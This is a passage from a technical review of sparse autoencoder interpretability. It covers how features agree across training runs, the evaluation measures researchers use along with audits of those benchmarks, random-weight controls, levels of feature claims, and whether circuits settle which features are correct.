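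Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs did, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, mention one suggested explanation, that the SAEs differed in how many latents never fired. A latent that never fires learns nothing that a second run could reproduce, so the measured agreement depends partly on which latents we count.

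The largest study of random seeds supports Paulo and Belrose on this point. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table shows some of their results for several types of SAE, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate cut-off for each latent.

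| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

TopK had more unstable latents than either alternative at roughly equal reconstruction quality, although it needed fewer active latents to reach that quality. None of these designs has solved the problem, since more than a fifth of the latents in every row are not classed as "stable".

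### Poor training or no right answer

Separate runs could disagree even if there is a correct set of features, because they might fail to find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local optima where training can get stuck.

Too little training data can also make separate runs disagree. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's, but only 2% of latents closely matched those of the reference. After 50 million, 29% did. Two SAEs can therefore both seem fully trained by reconstruction, the usual measure, while their latents are still changing.

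Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data will make two runs converge on the same features if training finds the best solution and every best solution contains the same features. The second condition is the point in dispute. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8%, so more data alone doesn't seem to be enough.

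Spare latents may also cause runs to disagree. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The best matches to the true features had an average similarity of 0.95, but the agreement between runs was only 0.77. Each run had found nearly all the true features, but the spare latents differed between runs.

This complicates a claim by Nelson and colleagues, who argue that if runs produce different dictionaries, they can't have recovered the truth. That holds for the dictionary as a whole. But two dictionaries can each contain all the true features and still differ in their other latents, in which case the latents that recur would be the ones to keep.

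### Stable subspaces

Two runs can also find different directions in the same space. Take three directions in a plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°. With non-negative strengths, they can rebuild every point in the plane, and so can three directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. No direction in the first set has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any in the second, so a threshold of 0.7 would count none of them as shared. (The score that Song and colleagues use ignores signs, so it would pair each direction with its opposite and report perfect agreement.)

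Gerasimov and colleagues think that something like this happens in GPT-2. The unstable directions occupied about 59–65% of the full number of effective dimensions, while the stable ones occupied 80–81%. The main axes of the unstable directions in one run also captured the unstable directions of other runs well. In a simulation with 32 dimensions, they placed 20 of 100 features in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 features reappeared in almost every run, but latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

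The simulation shows that the mechanism works in a plane, but that is a much tighter constraint than the one in GPT-2, where 59–65% of the space is roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way. Some independent support comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who, according to Shi and colleagues, found that directions from different runs matched weakly overall but better within individual manifolds. We should expect this if an SAE can tile a circle from any starting point.

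The runs agreed best on the latents that contributed most to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Even when the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for the difference in frequency, reconstruction and predictions worsened much less.

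### Training SAEs to agree

Some researchers have tried to narrow the choice of dictionaries during training. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, put the latents in a fixed order and ask the SAE to reconstruct the activation from the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on. The loss is

$$\sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,\Big\|x - \sum_{i \le \ell} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|^2,$$

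where $p(\ell)$ is the weight on the reconstruction from the first $\ell$ latents. A Matryoshka SAE does this for only a handful of values of $\ell$.

The hope is that putting the units in order also fixes their directions. The order alone wouldn't help, since matching already ignores it. Without sparsity, any two perpendicular axes describe a plane equally well, but if the first axis also has to do as well as possible alone, it must point along the direction in which the data vary most.

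Wang and colleagues state a theorem that, when the sparse code is unique, the best ordered SAE recovers the true features exactly, from most to least frequent. I don't think this can be right when features occur together. Tilting the first direction slightly towards the features that accompany it improves the reconstruction from the first latent alone in proportion to the tilt, but worsens the full reconstruction only in proportion to the tilt squared, so a small enough tilt lowers the total loss. This is the hedging that Chanin and colleagues found in narrow dictionaries.

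In a simulation with 100 features, ordering the latents raised the agreement between runs from 0.57 to 0.66 and the similarity to the true features from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma 2 2B, the earliest latents agreed better than those of a Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen group sizes, but the advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 of the 4,096 latents, and average agreement over the whole dictionary was lower.

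Levinson's method targets atomicity instead. It trains a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalises each direction $d_i$ that the meta-SAE can rebuild easily. If $\hat d_i$ is the meta-SAE's version of the direction, the penalty is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat d_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The number $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. The two SAEs take turns, so the main SAE keeps moving away from whatever combinations the meta-SAE has learned.

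On GPT-2 Large, this reduced a measure of how much latents fire together by 7.5% and improved the scores of automatically written descriptions by 7.6%, but squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Separate latents for "too hot" and "me too" replaced a single latent for the word "too". The "too hot" latent could itself be a combination, since it fires mainly where the text expresses regret or a bad outcome. Levinson did not report whether separate runs found the same latents, so we don't know whether more atomic latents would also be more reproducible.

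A more direct approach is to train several SAEs and keep the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from their runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the most frequently recurring ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, this SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. So the unstable latents aren't needed for a good reconstruction, but identifying them takes several training runs.

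### Agreement that comes from the method

Agreement between runs can easily be an artifact of how they were set up. Archetypal SAEs, which build each direction as a weighted average of representative data points, had a reputation for stability. Brzozowski and Chung found that the runs in the original comparison had all started from the same dictionary, so the distance between them was zero before training. With independent random starts, the archetypal SAEs were still about 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

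Wang and colleagues found high agreement between ordered SAEs trained on different datasets from the same seed, but they suspect this is because the later latents had barely moved from their starting positions. Cosine similarity can also mislead. If all the activations lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, any two directions built from them will look similar. In Brzozowski and Chung's data from Pythia-160M, the average similarity between cluster centres fell from 0.36 to 0.002 when they subtracted the mean activation.

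Runs that start independently can still share a bias from their loss function. Both seed studies found that TopK SAEs agree more across runs when fewer latents are active, but Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in sparser SAEs. Increasing sparsity can therefore make runs agree more while making their latents worse at detecting the concepts they seem to represent.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the large group of stable latents disappeared. The text and training method were the same, so they alone can't explain the agreement found in the trained model. This is good evidence that the stable latents reflect something the network learned, though the SAE's own biases may still shape how it is divided into latents.

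One way to try to remove this bias is to train the SAE on what the network does with its activations. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and others (2024) that did this by training SAEs only to preserve the network's output. Those SAEs learned different features from different seeds, while SAEs trained to rebuild the activations were stable. Preserving the output evidently constrained the choice of latents less than rebuilding the activations did.

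## Measures for comparing decompositions

Agreement between runs can't show which decomposition is right, because separate runs can produce the same error. Researchers also score decompositions directly. The coloured shapes example provides a quick check on these scores. The network has six directions (three colours and three shapes), and a rival dictionary has nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. A measure that identified the network's own features would rank the six-direction decomposition above the nine-direction one.

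### Reconstruction and sparsity

The most common measure of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the share of variance it explains,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}.$$

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that does no better than always returning the average activation. Researchers report it alongside the average number of active latents, called L0, because an SAE can easily explain variance if enough latents are active. They usually prefer the SAE that explains more variance at the same L0.

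Both shape dictionaries explain all the variance, but the one with six directions has an L0 of 2 and the one with nine has an L0 of 1. The standard comparison therefore ranks the nine-direction dictionary first, even though it is the wrong one.

Explained variance also rewards an SAE for describing whatever is large, which may not be what matters to the network. Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John. One attention head uses both the name the model should output and the repeated name, and removing either from the activation has a similar effect on the model's answer. Over a wide range of settings, their SAEs learned clear latents for many names as the correct answer but few as the repeated name, where the vectors were slightly shorter. When they shrank the correct-answer vectors, the SAEs learned more latents for repeated names. They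 call this effect feature occlusion.

### The loss after replacement

To measure what matters to the network, we can replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions while the model runs and see how much worse it predicts text. The result is often reported as the fraction of the loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

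where $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss when the activations are replaced with zeros or with their average.

The choice of baseline can make an SAE look better than it is. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the SAE raises it to 3.2. If removing the activations raises the loss to 5, the SAE recovers 90% of that increase, but if removing them raises it to 10, the same SAE recovers 97%.

Averaging over ordinary text also hides rare failures. If a missing concept matters on one token in 10,000 and raises the loss there by 2, the average loss rises by 0.0002. The score is also computed for the whole dictionary, so it reveals little about any single latent. The set of six directions and the set of nine both recover 100%.

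Makelov and colleagues added a complementary test that keeps only the part of the activation the SAE failed to reconstruct, plus the average activation. If the model can still do the task, the reconstruction has missed information sufficient for the task. The test detects SAEs whose reconstructions work but whose errors contain a second copy of the same information.

### Explanation scores

Other measures test whether the latents can be explained. Usually, a language model reads texts on which a latent fires and writes a short description. A second model, given only that description, predicts whether the latent fires on other texts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested each description on 50 texts that activated the latent and 50 random texts that didn't, so guessing would score about 0.5.

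The score depends heavily on the test texts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set will probably contain neither. The description "mentions of Socrates" then gets a perfect score even though it omits Los Angeles, because it correctly predicts that the latent never fires on those texts.

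Including equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts fixes that problem but leaves another. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent did not activate on the prefix "al-", but random non-activating texts would rarely contain Arabic, so the description "Arabic script" could still score very well.

Zhang and Wang propose a harder test called DAME. A judge receives a description of a latent and must rank three texts on which it is weakly, moderately and strongly active. Random guessing succeeds one time in six. They tested DAME on 80 synthetic features, comparing each correct explanation with one that reversed the strong and moderate cases. DAME scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features, while scoring methods based on whether a latent fires did so for at most 22.

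Even a perfect explanation score would not distinguish between the two shape dictionaries, because "red" and "red triangle" both accurately describe their latents.

### Sensitivity

A latent is sensitive if it fires reliably when its concept is present. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, devised a way to measure this without first writing a description, since a bad description could make a good latent look insensitive:

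1. Collect 15 short texts on which the latent fires.
2. Ask a language model to write ten new texts like them.
3. Count the share of new texts on which the latent fires.

The test was run on an SAE with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth. So about 6% of the latents that looked most interpretable were poor detectors of what they seemed to represent.

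The latents might have failed to activate because the generated texts were poor examples, so the researchers mixed these texts with real examples and asked human judges to compare them with other examples for the same latent. The judges called 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real examples "indistinguishable" from those other examples. This is fairly strong evidence that the latents were missing relevant cases, although the study used only 62 failed texts.

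Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. This fits with Chanin and colleagues' finding that wider SAEs show more absorption. However, Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the latents in the widest SAEs, mainly because they fired too rarely or stopped firing when the texts were shortened. We don't know whether the excluded latents follow the same trend.

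The method scores each latent against its own examples, so it doesn't penalise a latent for being narrow. A red-triangle latent that fires on every new text about red triangles gets a perfect score, even if the SAE has no working latent for "red".

### Description length

L0 ignores the size of the dictionary. Description length charges for it, by counting the bits needed to send the data to someone who doesn't have it:

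$$L = L(\text{dictionary}) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[L(\text{code}_n) + L(\text{error}_n)\big].$$

For each of the $N$ activation vectors, the sender states which latents are active and how strongly, then corrects any reconstruction error. Under the minimum description length principle, the best description is the one with the shortest total length.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tried comparing decompositions by the total information in the autoencoder and the data, hoping that the best decomposition would minimise it. But the total did not generally track how interpretable they found the latents or how sparse the codes were. Runs with hundreds of active latents and low error could have a lower total than sparser runs with more error.

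A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If the errors are Gaussian and we encode them at a fixed, fine precision, halving their standard deviation saves one bit per dimension, or 512 bits per vector in the 512-neuron layer they studied. Identifying one of 4,096 latents takes 12 bits, and encoding its strength might take another 8. The saved bits are therefore enough to encode 25 more active latents per vector, however hard those latents are to interpret.

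In *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey treat an SAE as a method of lossy compression. To find what they call an MDL-SAE, we set an acceptable level of reconstruction error, then look for the SAE that meets it with the shortest description. Because the acceptable error is fixed, slightly better reconstruction can't make up for a dense code.

They also require "independent additivity", meaning that we can understand what each latent contributes without knowing which others are active. When they applied the approach to images of handwritten digits, the best SAEs had latents for substantial line segments. Using a latent for each whole memorised digit requires a very large dictionary, while building digits from tiny fragments requires many latents to be active at once.

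The coloured shapes show how much depends on the method of encoding. Suppose that:

- activations have six dimensions, and each number in the dictionary costs 8 bits;
- the nine combinations are equally common;
- strengths never vary, so we ignore the cost of stating them;
- both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so errors cost nothing.

The six directions then take $6 \times 6 \times 8 = 288$ bits and the nine take 432, a difference of 144 bits that we count only once. The table gives the number of bits per input for three ways of stating which latents are active.

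| Method | Six directions | Nine directions | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name each active latent from the full list | 5.17 bits | 3.17 bits | 72 inputs |
| State for each latent whether it is on | 5.51 bits | 4.53 bits | about 147 inputs |
| Name one colour and one shape, or one combination | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits | never |

In the first row, naming one of six latents takes $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits, and we do it twice, while naming one of nine takes $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits once. In the second, a latent that is on with probability $p$ costs

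$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average, so the totals are $6H(\tfrac13)$ and $9H(\tfrac19)$. In the third, we use the fact that exactly one colour and one shape are always active. Each takes $\log_2 3$ bits, and together they cost exactly as much as naming a combination.

With the first two methods, the nine directions give a shorter description once there is enough data. Larger dictionaries only increase the amount of data needed. With 100 colours and 100 shapes in 200 dimensions, the combination dictionary takes about 15.7 million more bits to describe, but naming its latents from the full list still takes 2 fewer bits per input. Its total description is therefore shorter after about 7.8 million inputs, far fewer than the 8 billion vectors on which Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs.

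Only the third method always favours the network's own directions, and it requires knowing that the latents fall into groups with exactly one active latent in each. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest building SAEs with hierarchies of latents, which could exploit some dependencies of this kind. Varying strengths would also favour the six directions, as they did when we counted active latents. Description length can therefore penalise needless splitting, but it doesn't single out one dictionary until we have chosen a precision, an amount of data and a code.

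### Tests with known answers

None of the measures so far compares an SAE with the right answer, because for most networks nobody knows it. Makelov and colleagues built a partial substitute for the sentences about Mary and John. They labelled each sentence with the name the model should output, the repeated name, and which of the two names comes first. For each value $v$ of a label $i$, they averaged the activations of the sentences that have it and subtracted the overall average:

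$$u_{i,v} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{label } i = v] - \mathbb{E}[x].$$

One test changes "Mary" to "Anna" in the model's activations by subtracting the Mary vector and adding the Anna vector. The baseline replaces the whole activation with one from a sentence that contains the other name. The model predicted the same next word under both edits more than 80% of the time, for every label and every part of the circuit tested. So a sparse decomposition into these three labels works well here, though other decompositions might too.

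An algorithm could then choose any SAE latents to remove or add, so the latents didn't have to match the humans' concepts. Editing SAEs trained on sentences from the task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the output name, but it required altering more latents than with the supervised dictionary. For SAEs trained on general web text, it often took 32 or more changes to produce a detectable effect.

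As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the task with their directions frozen at random values. These controls did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the task, so the test can distinguish learned directions from random ones. But the controls did about as well as the SAEs trained on general text, the kind most researchers use. The researchers had not tuned their SAEs thoroughly, so better-tuned ones might have performed better.

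Board games provide a longer list of known properties. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used networks trained on records of chess and Othello games. The moves determine the board, so the researchers could measure how well the best latent detects each property, such as "there is a knight on F3". They also tried to reconstruct the whole board from latents that were rarely wrong when they fired. SAEs recovered much of the board but did not match linear probes trained with the correct labels.

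Knowing the board doesn't fully reveal the network's features, though. Probes on the Othello network could read "my disc" and "your disc" much more easily than "black" and "white", so a test based on black and white discs could have failed an SAE that had found exactly the features the network uses.

With synthetic data, the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these was BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs instead of on each input. It matched only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth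 type, TopK, found 99.9% of the features, which shows that the task was possible.

When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations reasonably well from directions that are mostly wrong.

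### SAEBench and its audit

SAEBench, a benchmark suite that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released in 2025, combines many of these measures with several tests of usefulness. In sparse probing, a simple classifier has to recognise a labelled concept, such as a person's profession, from only a few latents. The others involve changing the activations:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which every doctor is male. It measures how much of the bias disappears when we switch off the latents most associated with gender.
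- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** switches off the latents most important to a classifier for one class and checks whether this spares the classifiers for other classes.
- **RAVEL** swaps latents to change one fact about something, such as which country Paris is in, while leaving other facts alone.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the reliability of these measures, partly by running each one five times on the same Gemma SAE with different random seeds. The last column of the table shows how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

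| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. When 500 latents were switched off, both SCR and TPP scores also got worse over the course of SAE training, which would imply that an SAE is better before it has learned much.

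Chanin then trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data with 16,384 known features, many in hierarchies, and compared each score with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing scores agreed fairly well with this match, with a rank correlation of 0.82 when probing used 16 latents to detect combinations of features. TPP's correlation was about zero at its standard setting. SCR's was 0.65 at its standard setting but −0.64 with 500 latents switched off. Even at the standard setting, SCR ranked 11 of the trained SAEs above an artificial SAE that had the correct directions and strengths for the 4,096 most common features.

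Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP. Sparse probing has a subtler weakness in that its scores cluster near the maximum. In tests on detecting single features, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The scores used to compare SAEs often fail to separate similar ones. Chanin trained four SAEs that differed in a single setting, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores separated the four with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different SAE scored best with each seed. Rankings of the four SAEs by different measures had an average correlation of only 0.08, compared with 0.44 for SAEs that were deliberately very different. Researchers often justify new SAE designs with small gains on these measures, and some of those gains may be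 noise.

The synthetic test is based on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, which is one of the points in dispute. A measure that passes the test could still mislead us about a network that uses curves or circles to represent features.

### SAEs with random parts

If a score reflects what an SAE has learned, preventing it from learning should lower the score. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one control, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so that chance largely determined which inputs each latent responded to. In a third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, using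 the better way of drawing the random values for each control.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also had an explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the standard measures are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

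This is an important warning, but calling the control that came closest "random" is an overstatement. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. So a soft-frozen latent can learn a great deal about a feature, and its encoder is also free to learn. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such latents are extremely unlikely to match a given feature closely, but a partial match may be enough for a good score.

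The fully frozen controls, which are more random, did clearly worse on reconstruction and RAVEL, but random directions lost only 0.03 on sparse probing with one latent. Across all models, layers and controls, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and scored significantly higher in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and RAVEL. On layer 19 of Gemma, though, every BatchTopK SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on RAVEL, so scores barely differed between learned and random parts.

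Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train these controls and report the gaps between its scores and theirs. That seems sensible, because a score of 0.72 is hard to interpret without knowing that an SAE with random directions can get 0.69.

### Criteria for a whole dictionary

Zhang and Wang think the deeper problem is that researchers have kept adding measures without saying what a decomposition is for. They propose that latents should form a set of "atomic interpretable units", which people can use to say what a network's behaviour depends on. Ideally, units and concepts would match one to one. They derive five criteria from this: a dictionary should have no two latents for the same concept, cover every concept, give each latent only one concept, contain only latents that fire on some input, and use few latents on any one input.

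They also object to averaging scores equally over all latents, because a mistake about a frequently active latent distorts far more explanations than a mistake about a rare one. They define a latent's dominance as its average share of the total strength of all latents on an input. In the SAEs they examined, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the total, in dictionaries of thousands.

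Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents scored slightly lower on DAME than the rest (61.8% against 64.1%). The gap was clearer for TopK SAEs and not significant for two of the seven designs. Dominant latents also had about 1.6 times the average number of near-duplicates (other latents with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7).

Some of these near-duplicates fire in different places. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, and they fired together only seven times. When Zhang and Wang added either direction to activations where neither latent was active, the effects on the model's output were very similar. They call this "feature sharding", and they worry that a researcher tracing the model's behaviour would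 see two separate causes where there is really one effect.

The criteria help find faults like this, but they don't determine the right dictionary. Zhang and Wang define them relative to a set of concepts at a chosen level of detail. The six directions satisfy the criteria if that set contains colours and shapes, and the nine do if it contains their combinations. Latents with similar directions that tile a circle would also count as redundant, whether or not the network uses the circle as a single unit. Dominance measures how strongly a latent fires, which may differ from how much it affects the output.

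### Six levels of claim

Many disputes about these measures arise because people use a score for one kind of claim as evidence for another. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The last column of the table roughly matches these levels to the measures above.

| Level | What has to be shown | Relevant measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activations | Any successful probe |
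| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder recovers it to within a stated error | Probing with a fixed tolerance |
| 3. Identification | The feature's direction itself is recovered, apart from order, sign and scale | Synthetic data with known directions |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when reconstructions replace its activations | Loss after replacement |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Editing tests such as RAVEL, in part |
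| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to | None of the above |

Editing tests only partly meet the fifth level because they usually check whether the output changed as intended, but not how the edit changed it. Explanation scores and sensitivity don't belong in the table. Explanation scores measure whether a description fits a latent, and sensitivity measures whether the latent fires consistently, but a latent can do well on both without matching anything the network uses.

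Shi and colleagues stress that meeting one level doesn't imply meeting the one before it. The nine combination directions meet the fourth level perfectly, since the model behaves the same with their reconstructions as with the original activations, but they fail the third. The third and sixth levels matter most for deciding whether a network has one correct decomposition, but the standard benchmarks for language models don't measure either directly.

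### Judging a decomposition by its use

One approach is to ask which decomposition is best for a particular job, rather than which is correct. A monitor that flags red triangles needs only one latent from the nine-direction dictionary. The six-direction dictionary is more convenient for changing an object's colour without changing its shape. Being less suited to one of these jobs is no reason to call a dictionary wrong.

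Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved towards this position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and checking progress empirically. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose researchers wrote "Towards Monosemanticity". Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

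Several of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people may learn less from reading their output. Investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text have become useful enough that some of Anthropic's monitors are based on them. This is evidence that full decomposition is hard with current methods, but it doesn't settle whether a correct decomposition exists.

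If usefulness is the only standard, SAEs also have to compete with methods that don't decompose anything. Chanin cites studies in which logistic regression beat probes built on SAE latents, and in which prompting steered models better than SAEs did. But training a classifier or writing a prompt requires knowing what to look for. The case for a decomposition is strongest when nobody knows this, for example when a model misbehaves in a way no one has seen before.

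That is also where the pragmatic position is weakest, because there are no labelled examples on which to measure usefulness. A latent could pass every available test and still miss new cases, for example because of absorption. A pragmatist can reply that researchers can hide an unusual objective in a model and see whether a team that hasn't been told about it can find it. This is a good test of whether a tool helps with unknown problems, though a planted objective may be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training.

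## Whether circuits settle which features are right

Most tests so far compare a decomposition with a layer's activations, with labelled concepts or with the network's final output. Few check whether the next layer works with the same units. Some researchers think we can't identify a network's features without checking this, because a layer's activations alone don't contain enough information.

### Two networks with the same activations

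Suppose two networks calculate prices for the coloured shapes. An object's price is the sum of an amount for its colour (1 for red, 2 for green, 3 for blue) and an amount for its shape (10 for a triangle, 20 for a square, 30 for a circle), so a red triangle costs 11. At one layer, both networks represent an object the same way, with a strength of 1 on its colour direction, 1 on its shape direction and 0 on the other four.

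In the first network, which we can call the adding network, the next layer has six neurons. Each reads one of the six directions, and the output is the sum of their activations multiplied by the six prices. In the second, the lookup network, the next layer has nine neurons, one for each combination. Its red-triangle neuron computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x_{\text{red}} + x_{\text{triangle}} - 1),$$

which is 1 for a red triangle and 0 for any other object, and the output multiplies it by 11.

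Both networks price all nine objects correctly. The table shows what happens when we change the shared layer's activation for a red triangle.

| Change to the activation | Adding network | Lookup network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 |
| Replace red with blue | 13 | 13 |
| Remove the shape | 1 | 0 |
| Halve both strengths | 5.5 | 0 |

If a layer's features are whatever the next layer reads, the adding network has six features and the lookup network has nine. But both networks produce the same activations, so a method that uses only activations must return the same dictionary for both. That dictionary is wrong for at least one of them, and more data or better training would not fix it.

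Replacing red with blue doesn't distinguish the networks either, because it produces the same activation as a real blue triangle. To tell them apart at this layer, we need activations that no real object produces, or we can look at the next layer's weights, which is easy in a network this small.

### Meaning as use

Smith makes a similar point about labels for latents. Paraphrasing Wittgenstein, Smith argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and sees no reason to expect that use to be the same everywhere. In Smith's study of how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, several latents from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Across a wide range of text, though, many of these latents fired most strongly in narrower situations. A researcher who labelled them from their strongest examples could miss their role in the relative-clause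 circuit.

Smith also suggests that circuits could be the primary objects, with features as a by-product of some of them. If so, interpretability researchers usually work in the wrong order, looking for features first and then for the circuits that connect them.

However, a feature's meaning can't come only from how the network uses it. The adding network would work the same way if its first three directions stood for countries instead of colours. A reader of a post on activation-based methods makes this point about safety, arguing that a classifier that separates A from B may be safe or dangerous, and that we can't learn what A and B are from its weights alone. We also have to know which inputs activate each unit.

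### Features of the activations and features of the model

That post, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* from Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which describe their statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. One way to find features of the model is to look for the decomposition that gives the whole network the simplest causal graph. In the adding network, the six property directions need six connections to the next layer. Nine combination directions would need 18, because each would connect to one colour neuron and one shape neuron.

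The post includes a version of the coloured-shapes problem and several other cases. In one, a network receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve but treats them as unrelated, so the curve is a feature of the activations but not of the model.

Another case concerns the by-products of a computation. Suppose a layer has to compute $x^2$ for whole numbers from 0 to 3. Three neurons can do it:

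$$x^2 = \text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-2).$$

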